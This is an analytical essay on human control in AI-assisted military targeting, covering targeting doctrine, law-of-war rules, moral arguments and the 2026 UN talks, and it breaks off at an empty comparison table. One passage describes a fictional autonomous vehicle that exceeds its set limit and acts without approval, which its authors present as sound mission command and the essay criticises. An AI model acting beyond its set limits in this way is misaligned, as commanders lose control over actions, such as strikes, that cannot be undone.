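# Human control and civilian-casualty limits in AI-assisted military targeting

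## How a strike is decided and what the law requires

In military targeting, armed forces choose what to attack and how. Most of the work happens at desks, well before anyone fires. Staff gather intelligence, build a file on each candidate target, pick a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and ask a commander for approval. Several armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) in this work, mainly to sift surveillance data and propose targets faster than analysts can. Almost all of them say a person still decides whether to strike. Many also set casualty limits, which are numbers of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs approval from a higher level of command.

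### The targeting cycle

The United States publishes its targeting procedure in some detail. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out a six-phase cycle, and staff may run the phases partly in parallel.

In the first phase, the commander of the operation sets objectives and issues guidance on which targets matter most, what criteria identify them, what forces may do to them, and who else may approve them. Rules of engagement, the orders on when, against what and on whose authority the military may use force, constrain every later step. AI has a small part in this phase. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a Human Rights Watch briefing for United Nations talks, mentions large language models that summarise intelligence and generate courses of action for command staffs. Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting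 decisions. An identification criterion that a commander approves in this phase can also later become a setting in the software that searches for targets.

In the next phase, target development, analysts study the enemy as a set of systems, such as air defence or fuel supply. They look for the parts whose loss would do most damage and open an electronic folder on each candidate target. Intelligence agencies may then vet a candidate by assessing whether it has been correctly understood. The Joint Chiefs reserve this optional check for targets with a high risk of error, because vetting everything would overload the agencies. A board or similar body then validates the candidate by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Validated targets go on a target list, while hospitals, schools and other protected places go on a separate no-strike list.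 AI is used more in this phase than in any other. Computer vision flags changes in satellite images, and other software infers from phone and social-media data who may belong to an armed group. If such tools greatly increase the number of nominated targets, the agencies will vet a smaller share of them unless they grow as well.

The third phase is the choice of weapon. Specialists work out the type and number of munitions needed to produce the desired effect on a particular part of the target. They also carry out collateral damage estimation (CDE), the standard procedure for predicting harm to civilians and civilian objects, which can produce a casualty estimate for the strike. According to reports that Human Rights Watch cites, US forces used AI-enabled software to help select munitions as well as targets in the air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026.

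The commander then makes the decision, which in a planned campaign means approving, rejecting or amending a prioritised list of targets, after which staff issue orders to the units. Software that ranks targets or recommends a course of action runs before the list reaches the commander. If the expected collateral damage exceeds the criteria for the theatre, the strike must go to the Secretary of Defense or the President. One such threshold is the casualty cut-off value (NCV), the casualty estimate above which a strike must go to a higher authority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that neither a mechanical process nor a casualty estimate may by itself determine whether to authorise a strike or refer it to a higher authority.

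In the fifth phase, a unit plans the mission and carries it out. Since the situation may have changed, the unit has to confirm that the target still matters and that its location is accurate. It also needs positive identification, which means establishing with a required level of certainty that the target is what the unit believes it to be. AI is used in this phase to recognize objects in drone video or to guide the munition from inside it. The sixth phase is an assessment of whether the strike hit, whether it had the intended effect, and whether the unit should attack again. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an explainer from the civilian-harm monitoring group Airwars, places AI in this last phase too.

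US forces do not have time for all this when a target is fleeting, such as a mobile missile launcher or a leader who has just been located. They then use dynamic targeting, usually within the current 24 hours, which has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Positive identification happens during "fix". Planned targets go through the same steps during execution, but to confirm earlier decisions. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), Italy maintained that only dynamic targeting always requires identification to wait until the execution phase, so even close allies differ on when this check must happen.

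The standards of diligence are in principle the same for a fleeting target, though the Joint Chiefs accept that analysts may know less about the target before the strike. The commander of the operation may accept a higher risk for certain urgent targets, and should make that tolerance clear beforehand so subordinates can act quickly. A good deal of the judgement in a fast strike therefore comes before the target appears, and AI could shorten the rest. The British army trialled a prototype, Project ASGARD, in Estonia in 2025, and its backers presented it as cutting the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. The claim concerns a prototype in an exercise, and faster processing does not give anyone more time to check the result.

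### Software that advises and weapons that select

Most of the tools in the cycle above are decision-support systems, which find, rank or recommend targets or estimate effects, and leave the decision to a person. Israel's Lavender and Gospel are the best-known examples. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Human Rights Watch counts Israel's Harpy, a munition that loiters over an area and dives on the radar emissions it detects, as an autonomous weapon system.

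Under article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, states must review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are legal. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass such a review. They are concerned about the use of these systems inside the targeting cycle, at a volume and speed that a review of the software alone would not reveal. A system's function can also change after approval. The American Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and operators later used it for targeting.

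People often describe human control by the person's place in a "loop":

- *In the loop*: a strike cannot go ahead until a person approves it. An analyst who must confirm or reject each target that software proposes is in the loop.
- *On the loop*: the system will proceed by itself, and a person can only stop it. A ship's defensive gun in automatic mode, firing at incoming missiles while an operator watches with the power to halt it, is the usual example.
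- *Out of the loop*: after activation nobody approves the attack or supervises it with the power to stop it. A Harpy hunting for radars on its own fits this description.

These labels describe who can start or stop an attack, but not how much that person knows or how long they have to think. Airwars invented a case as a warning about this. Software gives a man called Christo a score of seven out of ten for likely membership of an enemy army, which is just enough to classify him as a member. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, which includes machine-translated posts, phone contacts and camera sightings. The analyst skips part of it and confirms the score, and command quickly signs off. The story doesn't show how often this happens, but humans give every approval in it, and the arrangement would count as "in the loop" by any ordinary definition. Critics who ask for meaningful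 human control also want the person to have enough information, time, understanding and authority to determine the use of force.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, and they apply whatever technology the attacker uses. Assaad and Dorsey stress that commanders remain responsible for verifying targets and judging proportionality even when software has done the preparatory work.

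Article 48 sets out the basic rule of *distinction*, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct operations only against combatants and military objectives. Under article 52, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A bridge can therefore be a lawful target one week and a civilian object the next. In case of doubt, attackers must presume that a home, school or place of worship is not in military use. Article 50 likewise requires them to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. Civilians lose their protection from attack for as long as they take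 a direct part in hostilities.

Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject the view that an attacker must reach a single, fixed level of certainty about a target before striking. They argue that such a threshold neither reflects practice nor captures the balance that the law is meant to achieve. On their view, software that labels everyone with a score above seven as a combatant applies a rule that the law does not contain.

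*Proportionality* concerns attacks on lawful targets that will also harm civilians. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and property damage would be "excessive" in relation to the "concrete and direct" military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule allows some attacks that kill civilians, but it also means that confirming a target is a genuine military objective is not enough to make an attack lawful.

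*Precautions* are the practical duties in article 57. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and refrain if the expected harm would be excessive. They must call off or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit, and where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. The duty to minimise harm is separate from proportionality, so using a larger bomb when a smaller one is available and would suffice can break the law even if the civilian harm would not be excessive.

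Queguiner notes in an inventory of these duties that they extend only to what is feasible. The ICRC, the Red Cross organisation that promotes the law of war, calls the practical meaning of "feasible" controversial. What is feasible depends partly on urgency and on the available weapons and intelligence. Human Rights Watch argues that an armed force cannot choose a faster, AI-driven way of fighting and then cite a lack of time as its reason for skipping a check. That seems a fair reading of the duty of constant care, but it is an advocate's argument, and no court ruling is cited here to support it. Lawyers also disagree about whether article 57 requires a human being at all. Some read it as requiring an analysis, which a machine might one day perform as well as a person.

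The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. Wright (2012) explains in *‘Excessive’ ambiguity* that the US nevertheless accepted most of its provisions, including proportionality, as customary law, which binds states through general practice whether or not they join a treaty. The US has also ratified a separate protocol on mines and booby-traps with the same proportionality wording. But in applying the rule, US policy allowed a commander to count advantages that arise later or from related operations, while the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol calls for an advantage that is substantial and relatively close. Counting more advantages allows more civilian harm under the same rule.

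### What "excessive" means

Additional Protocol I gives no number or ratio for deciding when civilian harm is "excessive". Wright, a US military lawyer who advised a division headquarters in Iraq, once asked a panel of three specialists whether there was any consensus on the word's meaning. One answered that the harm would have to shock the conscience, another that it would have to be clearly unreasonable, and the third that it need only be unreasonable. When Wright surveyed the literature, the only agreement he found was that nobody can define the term.

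One of his examples shows the difficulty. Thirty-five enemy soldiers with a tank and four light armoured vehicles hold a bridge in a city. A three-storey apartment building beside the bridge may have between 36 and 72 civilians inside at any time of day. Destroying the position would let friendly forces move and begin to clear the area. Better intelligence could narrow the estimate of how many civilians are there, and modelling could estimate how many of them a given bomb would kill. Neither would show how many deaths the bridge is worth, because freedom of movement and human lives have no common unit. Comparing dead civilians with dead soldiers does not help either. A group of experts convened at Harvard in 2010 rejected that kind of counting and looked for a significant imbalance between harm and advantage. They thought a very important target could justify extensive civilian harm, but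 the ICRC commentary denies this.

Courts have applied what lawyers call the reasonable-commander test. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo. It asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Israel's Supreme Court similarly asked in 2006 whether the decision was one that a reasonable military commander was permitted to make. Some scholars give more weight to the commander's own good-faith view. Wright favours combining the two approaches, starting from the commander's honest estimates of harm and advantage and then requiring the balance between them to be objectively reasonable.

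Under all these versions, whether an attack is lawful depends on what was expected beforehand, so an attack that leads to an unforeseeable disaster may be lawful, and one that kills nobody by luck may be unlawful. Outsiders find this test hard to apply because they usually know the outcome but not the estimate. When a committee of the tribunal's prosecutor reviewed NATO's 1999 strike on the Serbian state broadcaster in Belgrade, it judged the toll of ten to seventeen civilian casualties high but not clearly disproportionate. Wright points out that the committee never mentioned in its analysis how many civilian casualties NATO had expected.

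The test also depends heavily on the information that reached the commander. If software supplied the identification and the casualty estimate, a court would have to consider whether it was reasonable to rely on them. The Harvard experts concluded that keeping expected civilian casualties within an approval threshold neither makes an attack lawful nor replaces the proportionality assessment. Yet for strikes below the threshold, whoever set it may have shaped the outcome more than the officer who approved the attack. A signed order for an AI-assisted strike therefore doesn't establish whether a person really made the decision or who determined how much civilian harm was acceptable.

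## Why a person should decide, and the arguments against

Since lawyers disagree about whether the law requires a human decision, much of the case for human control is moral. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) presented the main arguments to the UN Human Rights Council and called for national moratoria on autonomous weapons. Like most writers on the subject, he was writing about weapons that select their own targets, so the arguments apply only partly to software that advises an officer.

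### Responsibility for a death

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave one of the best-known arguments. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon commits what would normally be a war crime, nobody can fairly answer for the deaths.
3. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

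Sparrow regards the first premise as the minimum that respect for an enemy requires. The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. Identifying who is responsible also has a practical purpose, because courts cannot prosecute war crimes without doing so.

To defend the second premise, Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers are not to blame if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, or if the weapon has learned from experience and now acts in ways they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow thinks that the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the commander for the result. An officer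 who orders long-range artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place, but artillery doesn't choose its targets. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but do not understand enough to be responsible themselves.

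The argument is weakest in its second premise, which requires the machine to have a great deal of independence. Sparrow accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray, so his argument does not apply to a Harpy searching for radars. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and rejects as incoherent the idea of a machine that makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. If the machine does not really make the decisions, the people who built and deployed it must be making them.

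Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but think a person of high enough standing could volunteer to take that responsibility, which they call "blank check" responsibility. This partly answers the objection that it is unfair to punish an officer for a machine's choice, because the officer would have agreed to the risk. But the relatives of the dead would still not be given the reasons for the killing unless the volunteer also understood why the machine attacked.

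Heyns raises a related legal problem. Commanders traditionally answer for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it, but that test is hard to apply if a commander cannot understand the weapon's programming. He suggests that states could assign responsibility before using a weapon, record its operations and review the footage every time it kills. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, deny that there is a gap in responsibility, since a chain of human decisions always precedes a weapon's deployment. They are right that people are always among the causes, but Sparrow is asking for moral and legal responsibility, and a long chain can give everyone in it a reasonable excuse.

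The passage in Sparrow's paper most relevant to decision-support systems is a short one about fighter pilots. He describes software that turns radar data into icons showing whether each object is friend or foe and how much of a threat it poses. The pilot makes the final decision but relies on the icons and has very little time. Sparrow doubts that the pilot is fully to blame for an attack if the icon was wrong, so requiring human approval does not remove the problem of assigning blame.

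### Dignity

The second argument concerns the person who is killed:

1. Respect for people requires that only someone who can grasp the value of a human life may decide to end one.
2. Software cannot grasp the value of a life.
3. If software decides to kill a person, it therefore wrongs them, even if they were a lawful target.

Heyns argues that if it is inherently wrong for a machine to decide whom to kill, no level of technical competence can justify it, even if machines would save lives on average. The argument also applies to enemy fighters, whom the law otherwise allows an opponent to kill. He thinks a person must deliberate, where feasible, and take on the moral burden of each life lost. Human Rights Watch similarly objects that algorithms reduce people to data points.

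Critics reply that ordinary weapons are no better. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, based a later objection to autonomous weapons on the respect that combatants owe each other. A response with the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the contrast with accepted weapons illusory. A gunner who shells a position twenty kilometres away does not consider the individual people there either. A defender of the dignity argument can answer that somebody at least decided to attack that position and could have thought about who was in it. This answer is reasonable, but it makes deliberation by a person the test, and a rushed approval can fail that test too. In Airwars's invented case, the analyst who confirms Christo's score without reading all the evidence gives him little more consideration than the software did.

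Sharkey (2018) thinks human dignity is too ambiguous a concept to be the only objection to autonomous weapons, and that other weapons also violate it. She recommends combining it with other objections. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who kill with them as well as their targets, because killing becomes an authorised routine and moral restraint wears away. This argument is less abstract because it is partly a claim about behaviour, which evidence could support or weaken.

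The intuition behind the dignity argument is widespread. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country, but principled opposition to lethal autonomy was not broadly associated with opposition to the six uses taken together. On this evidence, the public objects much more clearly to a machine that kills by itself than to one that recommends whom to kill. A survey cannot settle a moral question, but public opinion has some legal relevance because the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience".

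### Legal judgement

The third argument starts from the proportionality rule:

1. An attacker must judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.
2. That judgement is an evaluation, and nobody can reduce it to measurement.
3. Software can only measure and calculate.
4. A person must therefore make the judgement.

The second premise is strong. As Wright's bridge example showed, better data cannot establish how many deaths a target is worth. Heyns adds that a target's value changes during a conflict, and that the usual legal interpretations rely on notions such as common sense and good faith.

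Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that the rules of distinction, proportionality and military necessity implicitly require human judgement. Heyns says that, on this view, any killing a machine decides on is arbitrary and so violates the right to life. But the drafters of the older treaties had only human commanders to write for, so their wording shows that they assumed a human would judge, but not that they required it.

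The third premise is the most vulnerable to technical progress. A statistical model might learn to imitate the verdicts of experienced commanders without anyone writing down a formula. But its developers would need a set of correct verdicts to train and test it on, and specialists disagree about what "excessive" means, so the developers would have to choose whose verdicts to copy. They would then be making a human judgement about acceptable civilian harm, far from the battlefield and perhaps without realising it.

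Heyns thinks a weapon that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law, while one that must tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. Some experts would have commanders assess proportionality and machines handle other tasks. This works as long as the facts behind the commander's assessment don't change. If a commander accepts a risk to civilians to destroy a headquarters and the staff then leave, either the weapon must be able to detect the change or someone must be able to stop it.

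### Whether machines would obey the law better

Supporters of autonomous weapons can argue that if a machine would kill fewer civilians than a soldier would, insisting on a human decision leads to more deaths. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed building an "ethical governor" into military robots to make sure they follow the law of war. As Heyns sets out the case, robots would not act out of revenge, panic, anger or fear. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot first to survive, while a robot could move closer and fire only if fired on. It could also leave a digital record for investigators. Supporters compare the robot with the humans who would otherwise decide, without claiming that it would never make mistakes. Some think that armed forces might one day have a duty to use such robots if they did better.

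Even well-trained people make decisions that go badly wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

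Ramos still wants humans to make lethal decisions in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he thinks soldiers can use context to infer intent in a way that software cannot. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. He also says that an AI system that flagged contradictions in the reports might have changed the outcome in 2009. His story is good evidence that a person can answer for a mistake, as Sparrow requires, but not that a person is less likely to make one. His suggestion about software implies that a machine acting alone should be tested against a person with better software.

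Heyns has two replies to the accuracy argument. First, even if each war killed fewer people, states that risked none of their own soldiers might fight more often, and the total could rise. Second, a machine that always met the legal minimum would never do more than that, whereas soldiers sometimes show mercy that the law does not require. Software also carries out the aims of people who may be angry, even though it has no anger itself. If a commander sets loose criteria for who counts as a fighter, the software will apply them at scale. The accuracy argument therefore depends on how people configure and use a system. The later discussion of how strikes are checked covers the evidence on whether AI has reduced civilian harm.

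### Control spread over an organisation

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who has studied military targeting, is closely associated with another objection, that both sides look for control in the wrong place. An approving officer who changes nothing may have less influence on the outcome than the people who worked on earlier phases of the targeting cycle.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, makes a similar case in *The End of the Loop* (2026), arguing that whether a person is "in the loop" depends on how the process is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a safe distance. DiNapoli adds that the phrase encourages officials to insert a human somewhere while ignoring earlier decisions, and concludes that the Pentagon should drop the loop concept and make meaningful human control its standard, secured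 by different means at different stages.

Hepworth and colleagues would also replace the word "control". Their term, *meaningful human command*, borrows from mission command, the military practice in which a commander states the purpose, the desired result and the limits, and subordinates work out how to get there. A machine would receive authority in the same way. The group argues that direct control needs a constant communications link, which an enemy can jam, and that it gives up the speed that armed forces want from autonomy. The military unit as a whole would be accountable, through its training, doctrine and rules.

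Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track. The detour would add 7 per cent, and the vehicle's message fails to get through. It takes the detour anyway because that serves the commander's overall purpose, and the commander approves partway through. They present this as mission command working as it should.

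The same sequence would be alarming in a strike, because approval given after a weapon had exceeded its limit on expected civilian deaths could not reverse any deaths. The vehicle's purpose was also uncontroversial, whereas the specialists Wright consulted could not agree on how much harm is excessive. Holding the unit accountable may be what Sparrow fears, unless the unit can still name the people who set the limits and knew what the machine might do within them.

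The objection is right that most of the influence over an attack comes before the last officer's decision, so an inquiry that questions only that officer will miss it. The officer is still needed because the people who wrote the criteria months earlier cannot know that a family moved into the building on the morning of the attack. The duty to call off an attack when circumstances change has to fall on someone who can still do so.

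### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a test that fits this spread of decisions. They build on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. As Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, summarise it, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision-making process that responds to reasons and that is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two conditions, both of which a system must meet:

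- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- *Tracing*: it is possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands the system and accepts responsibility for what it does.

The "system" here is best understood to include the people and procedures around the software. Neither condition requires a person to press a button at the last moment, and doing so may not be enough to meet either one.

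Suppose software recommends striking a house as a suspected weapons store because more vehicles have been visiting it. The commander has ordered the unit to avoid buildings that shelter displaced families. Several such families moved in during the past week, and the extra vehicles are theirs. The software has no data on displacement, so each new car raises the house's score as a target. An officer sees the score, a satellite image and a casualty estimate based on last month's population figures. The officer follows the procedure and approves the strike, and the bomb kills the families.

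A human was in the loop, but tracking failed because nothing in the process connected the commander's moral reason, which should have stopped the attack, to the facts on the ground. The families' arrival even made a strike more likely. Tracing may have failed too. The officer did not know what raised the score or how old the population figures were. The engineers knew the inputs but expected the unit to check for civilians, and the commander assumed the analysts had done so. All of them contributed, but none both understood how the system would behave in this situation and accepted responsibility for it.

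A second officer with the same screen would fix neither failure. To restore tracking, the unit would need recent information on displaced people and a rule that stops the strike when that information is missing. To restore tracing, it would need to appoint someone who understands the score and its blind spots, has the authority to suspend the software, and agrees to answer for its use. The unit could fix one failure without fixing the other. A well-trained officer who takes full responsibility may still be working from stale data, and software with excellent data may avoid the house for reasons nobody in the unit can explain.

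The two conditions do not specify whose moral reasons count. If only the commander's do, then a system that faithfully carries out the wishes of a commander who cares little about civilians is under meaningful human control. Its strikes could still be unlawful, and the commander would be accountable for them.

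## The official standards of human control compared

Governments, alliances and humanitarian organisations have written their own tests of human control. Most drafters were thinking of weapons that choose their own targets. The tests differ on who must exercise judgement, when, and how much that person must know.

### "Meaningful human control" in the UN talks

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate in 2013 through Article 36, a British weapons-policy organisation named after the treaty article on weapon reviews. The British government had promised that humans would always control its weapons. Article 36 replied that the promise meant little until ministers explained what control was, and it demanded meaningful human control over *individual attacks*. This wording rules out a single approval for an open-ended series of strikes. In later papers, the organisation said that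 control requires predictable technology, time to intervene, someone who is accountable, and accurate information about the target, the weapon and the surroundings. An operator who presses a button because a computer recommends it, without knowing why, does not have control in this sense.

In the same year, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. The CCW is a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts took over the talks in 2017. Many delegations adopted Article 36's phrase, but it never became agreed language. The United States preferred "judgment" to "control". Its delegates pointed out in 2016 that an operator could control every function of a weapon and exercise almost no judgment, if they reflexively approved the strikes it recommended. The argument is good,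 and it applies equally well to an officer who approves whatever a decision-support system proposes.

From 2024 the group worked on a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the November 2024 version prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The wording did not specify when people must exercise that judgement. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, the chair asked delegations in 2025 whether people could exercise it indirectly, before the system selects a target. If they can, an officer who sets a search area and a type of target in the morning may have met the requirement for an attack that afternoon.

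Delegations also argued over whether the definition should cover weapons that "identify, select and engage" targets or weapons that "select and engage" them. Adding "identify" can narrow the definition, because a weapon might fall outside it if a person did the identifying. Reaching Critical Will later reported that the chair had restored the word and added a paragraph to address that concern. The resulting draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), would also have barred states from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that they cannot use lawfully, except for a few kept for training and developing countermeasures.

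The Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) comments on the next major draft, from July 2026. The draft prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. It called for human judgement and control, and set out specific measures for achieving them. States would have to test the weapons in realistic and variable conditions, and the functions that identify, select and engage targets would have to be adequately predictable and reliable.

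The ICRC supported the draft as a basis for negotiation but regretted that it did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. It also regretted the loss of an earlier provision that restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. To explain that restriction, the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. A weapon looking for such a bus could strike after the bus had regained its protection, while a tank remains a military object.

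The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had made late changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The wording on control may have been among the changes. The chair spoke of "control and human judgment", and Türkiye used the same phrase in the transcript of the United Nations closing session. In the earlier order, "human judgement and control", the word "human" naturally applies to both nouns, whereas in the new order only the judgement clearly has to be human. Automatic transcripts are weak evidence for exact wording, but one side event at that session, listed on the UNODA programme, already had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. Türkiye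 also said that "control and human judgment" set no standard beyond existing law and did not require constant direct control.

### Russia, China and Israel

Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It agreed that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to decide what form the control takes. Under this position, each state would set a test it could hardly fail, and an outside investigator would have very little basis for judging its conduct.

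China has proposed banning only a very small class of weapons. In papers from 2018 and 2022 it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout the task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon with a working off switch would therefore fall outside the ban. Israel has argued in the talks that people exercise judgement throughout a weapon's development, testing and approval, and when deciding to use it. This resembles the argument that control is spread over an organisation, and it has the same weakness.

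### The November 2026 review conference

By August 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026). In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. According to the ICRC, 163 states supported that call. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's texts in December, and its resolutions do not bind states.

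The CCW works by consensus, so one party can block a decision that all the others want. At the review conference in Geneva that ended early on 21 November, about 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had formally proposed treaty negotiations but did not get them. Russia's procedural objections had already forced several meetings to be cancelled that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

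The compromise gives the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement" and insisting that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because the group has moved from listing the elements of an instrument to drafting one, but the states that oppose binding rules can still veto them in 2028.

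### The American directive

The United States has had a written policy since 2012. The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Its central clause requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". American officials have explained that the level varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and that human judgement does not require manual control.

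Other, more specific clauses require people who authorise or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or seek further instructions. Developers must test it against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though some defensive systems are exempt.

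Before the 2023 reissue, the Washington think tank CSIS stressed that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons neither bans them nor requires a human in the loop (*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*). Breaking Defense reported that the reissue added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group, but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but found the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

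The directive's coverage of decision-support systems depends on its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which is one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. Software in such a weapon may find, track and prioritise possible targets and point them out to the operator, provided the operator still makes the decision. These weapons generally don't need senior review. The directive applies less directly to a headquarters program that produces target lists, because the program may not be part of any weapon.

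CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a June 2026 presidential memorandum that ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. In July, Just Security treated the update as still pending and called for it to clarify categories that people routinely confuse. The deadline fell on 3 September, so a newer text may have replaced some of these clauses.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers a revision of American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish. The revision describes current practice as human in the loop and discusses future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and the need for ethical guidelines, but does not supply any. A Pentagon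 official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The directive does not require this, so the official was describing present practice, which the department could change without breaking its own policy.

### Britain, NATO and the Red Cross

Britain's main text is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, from November 2024. It applies to AI across the Ministry of Defence, whether or not the software is part of a weapon. It implements principles from 2022. Under these principles, human responsibility must be clear, means of control must be defined throughout a system's life, and the relevant people must appropriately understand the system and its outputs. Projects need a senior officer who answers for responsible AI, and the riskiest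 ones go to ministers. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean supervising the system live or setting its limits in advance.

NATO's six principles from 2021 also cover military AI of every kind. They call for lawful use, clear human responsibility, outputs that people can understand and trace, reliability, a way to switch off a system that misbehaves, and efforts to reduce bias. They do not specify who must make a judgement or when. They are political commitments that allies put into practice through their own procedures.

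The ICRC's 2021 position is much stricter but covers only autonomous weapons. It asks states to prohibit those that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons would face limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the presence of civilians. People would have to supervise them and be able to intervene in time. These limits are meant to let a person judge each use in relation to a specific attack.

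| Text | Who judges, and when | What the person must know | Does it bind? | Does it cover decision-support systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
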